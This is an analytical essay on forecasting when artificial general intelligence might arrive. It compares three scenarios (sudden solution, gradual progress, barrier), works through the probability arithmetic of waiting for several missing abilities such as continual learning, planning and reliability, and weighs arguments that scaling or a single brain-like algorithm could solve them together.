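# Three scenarios for reaching general AI and how to weigh them

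## The missing abilities and the three scenarios

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of human cognitive work at human level or better. People in the field disagree about how far off it is, and some say it already exists. Those who think it has not arrived usually point to a few abilities that people have and AI lacks, such as learning on the job, planning over long periods and getting easy things right every time. Researchers have worked on most of these abilities for decades. They might all arrive within a few years of one another, they might arrive one by one over a much longer time, or one of them might never arrive.

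### Old problems and short forecasts

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, Kantrowitz (2025) asked Hassabis, then head of that AI laboratory, what it would take to reach AGI. Hassabis named reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking a big task into successively smaller ones) and long-term memory. He said models were inconsistent and could not invent their own scientific hypotheses. He estimated that AGI was "probably three to five years away". By October 2026, when he had become chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, he had shortened that estimate to two to three years, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026).

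In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025), a critic of forecasts that AGI will arrive soon, found the list hard to reconcile with the forecast. Bouchard thought that all the problems on the list were decades old, and added that most of the new money in AI was going into larger models and very little into the science that Hassabis said was missing. Hassabis did not seem sure that his list was complete.

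The list and the forecast can both be right only if something else is also true. The missing abilities may all stem from one or two underlying problems. Hassabis leans this way. A year later he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs", and he put continual learning, memory and long-term planning under that heading. Or the problems may be old but nearly solved, in which case the decades already spent on them are a poor guide to the years left. He asks for "better" memory and "better" planning, which sounds like a matter of degree. Research may also move much faster now than in the 1990s because it has far more money and computing power, though Bouchard's point about where the money goes is an objection to this. A loose definition of AGI can't reconcile the list with the forecast, because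 Hassabis's definition is among the strictest.

Bouchard proposed that forecasters give a separate date for each ability instead of treating AGI as a single event, and guessed that this would push most people's forecasts later. Separate dates are a good way to state the disagreement, but forecasters first have to know which abilities AGI requires, and that depends on how they define AGI.

### What counts as AGI

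OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, points out that this definition leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means.

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he wants a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". He includes what Einstein did in physics and what Picasso did in painting, and he would add the physical skill of athletes. Sarma and colleagues describe one of the milder versions, which takes a well-educated adult as the standard. A system could match such an adult in every respect and still fall far short of Einstein, so a definition that requires "every cognitive task" also needs to specify whose cognition is the standard.

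A different tradition defines intelligence by learning. François Chollet, the researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests of AI, equates it with "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how little experience a system needs to pick up a new skill. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, takes a similar line: a large stock of skills, each learned slowly and inefficiently, does not add up to general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort the rival definitions partly by this contrast between doing tasks and learning to do them. They favor learning because it comes with a natural measure, the speed of adaptation, whereas a definition based on doing needs an ever-growing pile of tests. (They would also drop the term AGI, on the grounds that humans are not general either.)

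A system could meet one definition of general AI and fail another. One with ten thousand ready-made skills might outperform people at most paid work and still need a million practice hands to learn a new card game, so it would satisfy OpenAI's charter and fail Chollet's standard. A system that learned as fast as a bright school-leaver would meet Chollet's standard but at first fail OpenAI's, because it would not yet know how to do any job. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, sees this gap between having skills and learning new ones in current practice. AI companies now train models skill by skill, for example to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not near if they won't.

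The dispute over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a real case. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He was less clear about whether this was a formal declaration. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces an account in which Brockman calls AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

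Brockman has a case under the charter's definition, though not a conclusive one. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* describes a model that can fill out forms, update records, build websites and troubleshoot software largely on its own, but that scored only 59 percent on a test of realistic office tasks. Astra fails Hassabis's definition, since seven weeks after the model's release he still placed AGI years away. Results are mixed under the learning definition: Astra mastered nearly all of a set of unfamiliar puzzle games when the software around it preserved its reasoning between moves, but under two thirds when it didn't. Neither score shows that Astra would still know the games a week later.

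In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of current AI, called the model impressive but rejected the claim that it was AGI. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he also complained that announcing AGI without first defining it muddies the debate. The article notes that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had just done this.

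The most useful definition of AGI for working out when the missing abilities will arrive is a system that can do the full range of human cognitive work, which is close to Hassabis's definition without the athletics. The charter's definition is too loose for this purpose because a system might do most of the world's paid work while still lacking one or two of the abilities. The date of AGI would then not depend on when those abilities arrived.

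### Six abilities and their ages

Bouchard's own list has six entries, and it makes a convenient starting point.

Learning on the job, which researchers call continual learning, is a system's ability to keep learning after its release, much as a new waiter learns during the first week which regulars want the window table. Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) quotes Hassabis describing current models as "kind of frozen and put out into the world". The problem dates back to the 1980s, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in a 1989 study that a neural network trained on one set of additions lost the ability to do them while learning the next set.

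Long-range planning is the ability to split a distant goal into steps and smaller steps, and to keep the plan working when something goes wrong. Moving house requires it, because the van depends on the date of the keys, the packing depends on the van, and a delay to the keys upsets both. Programs that planned at several levels of detail appeared in the 1970s. Bouchard found papers from the early 1990s on hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a system learns such plans by trial and error.

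Learning from video would let a system learn how the world works by watching it, much as language models learn language from text. A toddler who has seen a few cups go over the edge of a table expects the next one to fall. A language model can give each possible next word a probability, but video has no comparable unit, and there are too many possible next frames to list. Programs that recovered motion from image sequences date from the 1970s, but most work on training neural networks to predict raw video is from the 2010s, so this is the youngest of the six.

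Data efficiency is the ability to learn from few examples, as when a child sees one pineapple and recognizes the next. By contrast, AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top rank in the video game StarCraft II, began by imitating 971,000 games between people, or about 18 years of non-stop play at ten minutes a game. It then practiced against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Work on data efficiency goes back to about 1970, when Patrick Winston at MIT wrote a program that learned what an arch was from a handful of toy-block structures.

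Generalization means coping with situations unlike the ones in the training data. A person who learned to drive in sunshine can still drive slowly through their first snowfall. In his 2022 open letter *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus recalled his earlier complaint that driverless cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but had difficulty with snow and rain. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began a theory of generalization in the 1960s, but it deals only with the easier part of the problem, new cases of the same kind as the old ones.

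Reliability is getting things right nearly every time, including the easy things. A bookkeeper who knows tax law thoroughly but makes up a figure on every fiftieth invoice is unreliable. In Sharma's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis gives the example of a system that wins gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still makes mistakes in elementary mathematics. The complaint goes back at least to the 1980s, when the builders of expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules, found that these programs failed abruptly outside their narrow subjects.

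Bouchard's claim that the problems are decades old therefore holds up, with some doubt over video. But the ages are imprecise, because a problem's start date depends on how broadly one describes it. Also, a problem that only a few people worked on in 1975 has not had fifty years of serious effort.

### How the lists differ

Hassabis and Marcus would each list different abilities. The table lists Bouchard's six first, then the items that only the other two mention. It combines several interviews from 2025 and 2026 for Hassabis and uses the 2022 letter for Marcus.

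| Missing ability | Bouchard | Hassabis | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning on the job | Yes | Yes | No |
| Long-range planning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning from video | Yes | Related: a model of how the physical world works | Related: following the plot of a film |
| Learning from few examples | Yes | Not by name | Related: handling rare events |
| Generalization | Yes | Not by name | Yes, as "outliers" |
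| Reliability | Yes | Yes, as consistency | Yes, as part of his definition of AGI |
| Reasoning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Long-term memory | No | Yes | No |
| Inventing hypotheses | No | Yes | No |
| Common sense, language, analogy | No | No | Yes |
| A sound method for building complex cognitive systems | No | No | Yes |

Only planning and reliability are on all three lists. Some of the disagreement is about names. Bouchard notes that Hassabis sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" and "continual learning" for the same thing. Hassabis's list also changes between interviews. Continual learning and consistency were on his list in both February and April 2026, but the February list also had creativity and long-term planning, while the April one, in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, had memory and reasoning instead. Marcus's list is four years old, and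 he has since softened his position somewhat. He welcomed evidence that Astra builds explicit models of the puzzle worlds it explores, which he had wanted from AI for nearly a decade, and said the key question was how robust the ability is.

All three lists could be too short. *The AI progress paradox*, an essay on why AGI may be further off than rapid progress suggests, argues that people discover how hard some problems are only after solving parts of them, as with self-driving cars. An ability that nobody has listed yet can only delay AGI. The lists could also be too long. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard says that AGI has to be able to see. Someone who thinks mainly of desk work might disagree and cross off video.

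### The scenarios as claims about dates

Each missing ability has a solution date, the year in which some AI system first has it at human level, even if that system exists only inside the company that built it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish this date from the later years in which the ability spreads into common use and then shows up in the economy. AGI can't arrive before the last solution date, and it may arrive somewhat later because a single system must have all the abilities. Marcus attached the same condition to a bet he offered on AGI, under which passing three of his tests with three separate systems would not count.

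With just three abilities, to keep things simple, the scenarios look like this:

- Sudden solution: after long resisting, all the abilities arrive within about three years of one another, say in 2031, 2032 and 2033.
- Gradual progress: every ability arrives, by degrees or one after another, but the dates spread over a longer period, say 2028, 2036 and 2051.
- Barrier: at least one date never comes, say 2028, 2036 and never.

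If judged only by dates, the three scenarios cover every possibility for a fixed list of missing abilities, and no two of them overlap. A sudden solution could still be decades away, with dates such as 2091, 2092 and 2093, and Bouchard could be right that AGI is far away under any of the three. But anyone who expects AGI within three years, as Hassabis now does, must expect every missing ability to arrive in that time. He is therefore committed to closely bunched dates, whatever he thinks about the cause.

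Solution dates are less precise than the examples suggest. When an ability improves gradually, its solution date depends on what level of performance counts as solved. A system that is right 99 times in 100 may be good enough to draft emails but useless for air traffic control. The same course of events can look gradual with a low threshold for reliability and a high one for planning, but sudden with a different pair of thresholds.

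### What "never" requires

People who say that AI has hit a wall can mean different things. They may mean a barrier in principle, which is a reason why no AI system, whatever its design or budget, could have one of the missing abilities. Neither Marcus nor Bouchard claims that such a barrier exists. Marcus wrote in 2022 that he did not consider outliers "a literally unsolvable problem", and Bouchard expects researchers to solve learning from video eventually, barring catastrophe.

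They do argue that current methods face a barrier. Marcus wanted the field to treat deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, as one tool among many. Bouchard holds that scaling (training larger models on more data with more computing power, without a new basic idea) won't enable models to learn from video. According to Hassabis, the AI researcher Yann LeCun goes further and considers today's large models a dead end. Hassabis himself is sure that these models will be a key component of AGI, but not sure whether they will be the only one. If there is such a barrier, it will last until somebody finds another method, and it could waste years of work and a great deal of money.

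A barrier can also be practical, such as too little money, power or data. Sarma and colleagues list compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation among the possible causes of another "AI winter", a period in which research advances dry up. Such a barrier might last a very long time, or forever if a catastrophe ended the research, but it can lift when chips get cheaper or politics changes.

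Only a barrier in principle means "never". The other two grades of barrier only cause delay, so someone who believes in one of them still has to choose between sudden solution and gradual progress for what happens afterward. The three grades are hard to tell apart from the outside, because in each case years pass without the ability appearing. A long stall is therefore decent evidence of a barrier but weak evidence of which kind it is.

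Real histories may also mix the scenarios. A few abilities could arrive one at a time over twenty years, and the rest together at the end. Or all of them could improve slowly for decades and cross the human level in the same short span. Judged only by dates, this would look the same as a sudden solution, even though no single year of research looked dramatic. A breakthrough might deliver four abilities at once and leave two that take another generation. And a barrier for current methods could produce a long stall followed by rapid progress, which is roughly what to expect if today's approach is a dead end and one new idea replaces it.

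## The arithmetic of waiting for several problems at once

AGI can't arrive until the last of the missing abilities does, so it can take far longer than a typical one of them. How much longer depends mainly on whether the solutions are related.

### Independent problems

Suppose each problem has a constant hazard rate h, the chance that researchers solve it in the next year if it is still open. At a rate of 5 percent, the average wait is 1/h, or 20 years. Because the rate is constant, past failure doesn't make a solution more likely, and the average remaining wait after 30 years without one is still 20 years.

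The chance that a problem stays open for a whole decade is roughly 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or 60 percent. The exact expression, for a rate that applies continuously, is e^(−ht), where t is the number of years and e is about 2.718. With h = 0.05 and t = 10 it comes to 61 percent, which leaves a 39 percent chance of a solution. If two problems are independent, the chance of solving both is 39 percent of 39 percent, or 15 percent. For k problems the formula is

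P(all k solved by t) = (1 − e^(−ht))^k

and for six problems it gives 0.4 percent. Someone who gives each ability a 39 percent chance of arriving within ten years is hardly a pessimist, but if the problems are independent, that person has to put the chance of getting all six at about 1 in 270.

The average wait for the last solution is the sum of the average waits between one solution and the next. While six problems are open, there are six chances of success each year, so the first solution takes an average of 20/6 years, a little over three. The next takes 20/5 years, then 20/4, and so on until only one problem is left, which takes the full 20. The total is 49 years, and the last problem accounts for about two fifths of it.

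| Number of problems | Chance of solving all within 10 years | Average wait for the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 20 years |
| 2 | 15% | 30 years |
| 3 | 6% | 37 years |
| 6 | 0.4% | 49 years |
| 10 | 0.01% | 59 years |

These figures apply when researchers work on all the problems at once. If they had to solve each problem before starting the next, the six waits would add up to 120 years.

Doubling h to 10 percent raises the chance of solving all six problems within ten years from 0.4 percent to 6.4 percent, a factor of 17. People who disagree modestly about how hard each problem is can therefore make very different forecasts for AGI.

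Real problems won't all have the same hazard rate, so the chance of solving them all by time t is the product of 1 − e^(−ht) for each problem, using its own h. With five problems at 20 percent a year and one at 1 percent, the ten-year chance is under 5 percent, and the average wait is at least a century because the hard problem alone takes that long on average. If a barrier in principle blocks one problem, its hazard rate is zero, so the product is zero for every t, however quickly the other five are solved.

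### A common cause

Now drop the assumption of independence. Suppose that one development, for instance a new learning method, would solve all six problems, and that it has a 20 percent chance of arriving within the decade. If it doesn't arrive, the problems remain independent, with average waits of 20 years. The chance of having all six solutions within ten years is then

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.004 = 0.203

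or about 20 percent. Separate solutions contribute only 0.3 of those 20.3 percentage points.

Even an unlikely common cause can have this effect. A 20 percent chance over ten years is about 2.2 percent a year, less than half the rate for any one of the six problems. If that annual chance stays the same after the decade ends, the average wait for all six falls from 49 years to 28.

The ten-year figure is 20 percent only if the development solves all six problems. If it solves five and the last has to be solved separately, the figure drops to 8 percent. If it solves four, the figure is between 3 and 4 percent. So a forecast of early AGI that relies on one big advance is also a claim about how many of the problems that advance would solve.

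### Shared ignorance of difficulty

Nobody knows the hazard rates, and this uncertainty can make the problems' solution times correlated even if they have no common cause. Suppose all six problems have the same rate, which is equally likely to be 1 percent or 20 percent. The chance of solving all of them within ten years is almost zero at the lower rate and 42 percent at the higher one, for an average of 21 percent. If the problems were independent and had a known rate of 10.5 percent, halfway between the two, the chance would be only 7.5 percent.

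The chance goes up only because the six problems are either all easy or all hard. If a separate coin toss decided the rate for each problem, the chance would be 1.2 percent, lower than if every rate were known to be 10.5 percent. Some link between the rates seems realistic, since a forecaster usually judges all the abilities using the same general picture of how AI research works. If that picture underestimates progress on planning, it probably underestimates progress on learning on the job too.

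Uncertainty about the shared rate also lengthens the average wait. At 1 percent a year, all six solutions take 245 years on average, and at 20 percent they take 12, so averaging the two gives almost 130 years. With a known rate of 10.5 percent, the average would be 23 years. Someone can therefore consistently believe that AGI has a one-in-five chance of arriving within ten years and that the average wait is more than a century, so a single "expected date" would leave out most of what they believe.

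### Spread and bunched dates

A high shared rate and a common cause both make an early finish more likely, but they produce different patterns of dates. A sudden solution of six independent problems means that researchers solve the other five within three years of the first. The chance of that is (1 − e^(−3h))^5, where h is the hazard rate for each problem. This is 0.005 percent when h is 5 percent and only 2 percent when h is 20 percent.

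For a sudden solution to be as likely as not, each problem would need roughly an even chance of being solved in any given year. No problem with those odds would have stayed open since the 1970s, so the odds must have risen recently. If they rose for all six problems at about the same time, the natural explanation is a common cause, so a sudden solution to problems this old practically requires one.

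Suppose instead that all six problems are slow and independent, but by luck researchers solve them all within ten years. To work out when each solution would probably come, we can use a calculation the physicist Brandon Carter made about evolution. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) considers a chain of random steps leading to intelligent life, each of which would normally take much longer than the Earth stays habitable. Carter called these steps "hard" and calculated when they would happen on the rare planets where all of them succeed in time.

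A slow problem has about the same small chance of a solution in every year of the period. If the solution does come within the period, it is therefore about equally likely to come in any of those years. With n such dates scattered over a period of length T, the dates divide the period into n + 1 gaps of equal average length. The expected date of solution number r is

r × T / (n + 1)

and the hazard rate has dropped out. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, stress this odd feature: given success, each hard step takes the same time on average, regardless of its difficulty. They also point out that the same model has described the build-up of mutations in cancer since 1953, and that the timing of cancers fits it.

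Carter's steps happen in a fixed order and the missing abilities need not, but the expected spacing is the same. If all six problems are solved within ten years, the solutions should come about 1.4 years apart, at roughly 1.4, 2.9, 4.3, 5.7, 7.1 and 8.6 years. With average waits of 20 years they come slightly earlier, because 20 years is not much longer than ten. The chance that all six fall within three years of one another by coincidence is about 1 percent. A common cause would put them close together, as long as turning the shared advance into each ability takes about equally long. If the problems all have the same high rate of being solved, many solutions come near the start and fewer come later.

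This gives a rough but usable test. Carter warns that the random scatter of each date is about as large as the gap between dates, so one history can look quite uneven without any common cause. The test is also weak until most of the dates are known. If researchers solved only three slow, independent problems in a decade, the three dates would fall within three years of one another by chance about 22 percent of the time.

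Even spacing doesn't prove independence either. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) examines five popular candidates for hard steps, from the origin of life to the origin of humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest, much as Carter's model predicts. But Mills and colleagues propose that none of the steps was improbable. They suggest that the Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for complex cells, animals and humans, and that each became possible once the environment had changed enough.

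Similarly, if each missing AI ability needs a different amount of computing power, and computing power grows steadily, the abilities could arrive one after another at regular intervals even though they all depend on computing power. Bunched dates would be good evidence of a common cause, but spread-out dates could mean either that the problems were unrelated or that they had a shared cause that worked slowly.

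### Ten conditions multiplied together

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Sanders and Allyn-Feuer (2023) listed ten conditions for transformative AGI, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplied the probabilities. They define transformative AGI, following the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, as AI that can do nearly all human work at or below the cost of human labor.

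| Condition, by 2043 | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI exist | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
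| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Most of the reduction comes from the technical and industrial conditions. Even without the five kinds of derailment, the estimate would be only about 1 percent.

Readers immediately objected that the conditions are correlated. For example, low running costs and a massive expansion of chip production would tend to go together. Sanders replied that the estimates already allow for this, because each one assumes the earlier conditions have been met. An unconditional estimate for chips and power, he said, would be far lower than 46 percent. His reply is mathematically correct, because the chance of A and B together always equals the chance of A times the chance of B given A, whether or not the two are correlated.

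People may not estimate such conditional chances well. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an essay on this kind of reasoning, describes how the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination in August 2015. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance of passing each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. At 50 percent each, the last two stages would have left him with a 25 percent chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets had him at 75 percent. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, and Silver didn't account for that in his estimates for the last two.

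One reader found the same fault in Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's estimate that the risk of a severe depression is about 0.5 percent a year. The reader argued that a world where AI is about to take over most work would probably be growing too fast for the usual risk to apply. Sanders answered that only an AGI's weaker predecessors can help build the factories and power plants needed to create it. He agreed that those predecessors would be useful by 2030 or 2035, but he expected them to speed things up roughly as much as past software tools had. He argued that automating half the work of a laboratory with 400 employees wouldn't be revolutionary, because it would only make the laboratory as productive as one with 800.

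The AI researcher Paul Christiano had a different objection. He called the argument "unnecessarily conjunctive" because it required every condition to hold, when success in one area could make up for failure in another. He compared it to a problem with five normally distributed quantities. Their sum has a 1 in 2 chance of being above its mean, but requiring each quantity to be above its own mean gives 1 in 32. When Sanders again pointed to his conditional probabilities, Christiano replied, correctly, that they don't help with this problem. Careful conditioning gives the correct chance that all ten conditions hold, but it doesn't show that AGI needs all ten.

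Robots are an example. Christiano thought that a sufficiently capable AI could manage with existing robot bodies, while a weaker one would need much better bodies. Sanders doubted that existing bodies were good enough for most jobs, even with a human-level mind in control. He noted that plenty of people would operate robots remotely for a dollar an hour, yet hardly anyone hires them. That is decent evidence about robots in 2023, but it doesn't show how much a more capable AI could compensate for their limits.

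Christiano also asked why wars should count as a separate condition, since a war makes AGI harder to build but not impossible. Sanders explained that the 70 percent was the chance that no war would delay AGI past 2043, and that most wars wouldn't cause such a delay. This answers Christiano's question but not a related objection, that the list has separate entries for events that slow AI down and none for events that speed it up. One reader gave a 20 percent chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make AGI by 2043 more likely.

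Long lists of conditions also tend to produce low estimates, whatever the subject. Ten conditions at 80 percent each give 11 percent, and at 50 percent each they give 0.1 percent. The conditions have to average 93 percent to give an even chance overall, and people are reluctant to give such high numbers. *The multiple stage fallacy* reproduces a list of faults in such estimates by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, who adds that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more stages. Halving the chance of failure at every step of Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's estimate, so that 60 percent becomes 80 percent and 90 percent becomes 95 percent, raises their result from 0.4 percent to 12 percent.

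Yudkowsky went too far in concluding that nobody should use the method. He had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics would succeed an egregious example. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each step, and that this works better than guessing the total. He wanted to see more cases before condemning the method. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that the opposite method, combining the chances of alternative routes, has its own bias. Anyone who lists ten independent routes to AGI and gives each a 10 percent chance ends up with a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

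Sanders acknowledged that the numbers were rough and said that forecasts above 60 percent for the first condition were "completely reasonable". He also said his estimate of the computing power AGI needs might be 10 to 100 times too high, which would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of the third condition. That change alone would leave the final estimate just under 1 percent. He and Christiano agreed that they differed most on how much AI would speed up its own development.

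The 0.4 percent estimate is also for a much stricter condition than the arrival of the missing abilities. An AI could do the full range of human cognitive work even if it existed only in a laboratory, was very expensive to run and had no body. The closest condition to that is the first, which Sanders described as having algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. He and Allyn-Feuer gave it 60 percent, assuming no derailment. Multiplying by all five derailment factors lowers that to 23 percent, which is probably too low for the easier goal because Sanders expected derailments to matter most when AGI would arrive only just before the deadline.

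### Nine components out of ten

A technology that needs ten components to work at all may show little sign of being nearly finished when nine of them exist. For example, an AI office assistant might depend on ten abilities, nine of which work perfectly while the tenth, keeping track of a long project, works 5 percent of the time. The assistant would complete 5 percent of its projects. If researchers then raised the tenth ability to 95 percent, that single improvement would take the assistant from nearly useless to very good. From the earlier low score, they could have learned a lot about the weakest ability but almost nothing about the other nine.

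This is a fair reply to anyone who infers from AI's failures at whole jobs that AGI must be far off, but it is a weak argument that AGI is near. With ten independent problems and an average wait of 20 years for each, researchers solve the ninth after 39 years on average and the tenth after 59, so about a third of the total time remains when nine of the ten components are in place. If the problems differ in difficulty, the last one open is also likely to be one of the hardest. The tenth component may also turn out to be several problems, in which case the count of nine out of ten was wrong.

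## Arguments that one advance could solve the problems together

A sudden solution to all the problems would need a common cause, and there are three serious candidates. The first is a general method that already exists and solves one problem after another as developers scale it up. The second is a basic learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. The third is AI systems that take over AI research and speed up work on every open problem at once.

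### A general method that absorbs separate problems

The case for an existing method has four steps:

1. Methods that improve with more computing power eventually beat methods designed for one problem.
2. One such method, training a large neural network on a great deal of data, has already taken over problems that looked unrelated.
3. The missing abilities are problems of the same kind (the weakest link).
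4. Developers can therefore get all of them by pushing the same method further.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the first step famous in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while. Then a method based on search or learning, which could use more computing power as it got cheaper, did much better. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied mostly on massive search, which dismayed people who had spent years trying to give programs a human understanding of chess.

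Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, says that supposed barriers for AI disappeared as developers trained models with more computing power. Critics had thought that models could handle grammar but not meaning, or that they couldn't reason.

Language processing is the best historical case. Until about 2015, translation, parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence) and question answering were largely separate fields with their own data and methods. Translation programs counted how phrases matched up in texts available in two languages. Parsers learned from sentences that linguists had diagrammed by hand. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, combined more than a hundred techniques for finding and scoring answers.

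In 2017 a team at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in a paper on translation. The transformer also did well at English parsing with little adaptation. A year later Google's BERT, a transformer that had learned by guessing missing words in ordinary text, set records on eleven language tasks after a little extra training for each. By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate and answer questions after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no extra training. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) adds that reasoning models followed the same pattern. Developers first built them for school mathematics and simple coding problems, and they turned out to be useful in many other fields.

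These breakthroughs came within about four years, after decades of separate work, which is close to the timing we would expect from a sudden solution. Parsing also shows that a problem can disappear without anyone solving it in its original form, since a translation program that needs no diagram of the sentence doesn't need a parser. Learning on the job might also become unnecessary if a system could rely on a large enough store of notes instead.

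But translation, parsing and question answering all start from text and produce output that can be written as text, and there was plenty of text to learn from. The missing abilities are more varied. It isn't obvious, for example, how training a model on more text before release would enable it to keep learning afterward.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes a modern version of the argument in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He traces most of what models can do to one simple process, training them to predict text, and measures progress by log-perplexity, also called loss. At a loss of 0.99, the level of GPT-3.5, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) is on average about as uncertain as choosing among 2.7 equally likely ones. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at 0.91, could reason productively in steps. Major advances in cybersecurity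 and mathematics came below 0.8. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. The same uncertainty applies to the missing abilities, so nobody can use a forecast of lower loss to predict when models will be able to learn on the job.

Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, objects that predicting words isn't the same as comprehension. His example was xAI's Grok 3, which had 15 times the computing power of its predecessor but still stumbled over spelling and couldn't label the parts of a bicycle. That example is nearly two years old, and models have improved enormously since. His distinction between loss, which measures errors in predicting text, and ability has held up better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*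 (2026) that loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

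Today's models rest on at least two advances, better prediction and reinforcement learning. Both were general, which supports Sutton's view, but reinforcement learning required new research because prediction alone had not produced the same abilities.

Bouchard's objection concerns generalization. Following Chollet, Bouchard argues that companies pay large numbers of people to write training examples for the cases models get wrong, which raises test scores but doesn't make the models any better at situations for which nobody wrote examples. Beren Millidge, who runs the technical side of the AI company Zyphra, is more optimistic. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said that researchers already see reinforcement learning improve models on tasks outside their training. When Patel asked what could still prevent superintelligence by 2036,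 Millidge answered that models might master everything people put into a test and still do worse in the real world, because generalization and continual learning had proved too hard. He thought this unlikely, but both abilities are on Bouchard's list.

Sutton himself doubts that language models are a good example of his lesson, because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

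### A missing core algorithm

Someone who agrees with Bouchard about current methods can still expect a sudden solution. The argument starts from the brain:

1. The human brain has all the missing abilities, and most of them come from one learning algorithm.
2. Researchers can find that algorithm or something equivalent.
3. Computers that already exist can run it.
4. Getting from the first promising version to human level takes a few years at most (the weakest link).

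Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, is the best-known defender of this view. He argues that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns by much the same method throughout. People use it for driving and quantum mechanics, which evolution can't have prepared them for. In an experiment reported in 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur redirected the nerves from one eye of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The grown animals responded to light through that pathway as if they saw it, which supports Byrnes's claim.

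The case of Henry Molaison is evidence against a single solution. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of his hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, to treat his epilepsy. Molaison kept his intelligence and could still learn new movements with practice, but he could no longer form lasting memories of events. Human reasoning and one important kind of learning therefore depend on partly different parts of the brain. An algorithm that reproduced only the cortex might not provide all the missing abilities.

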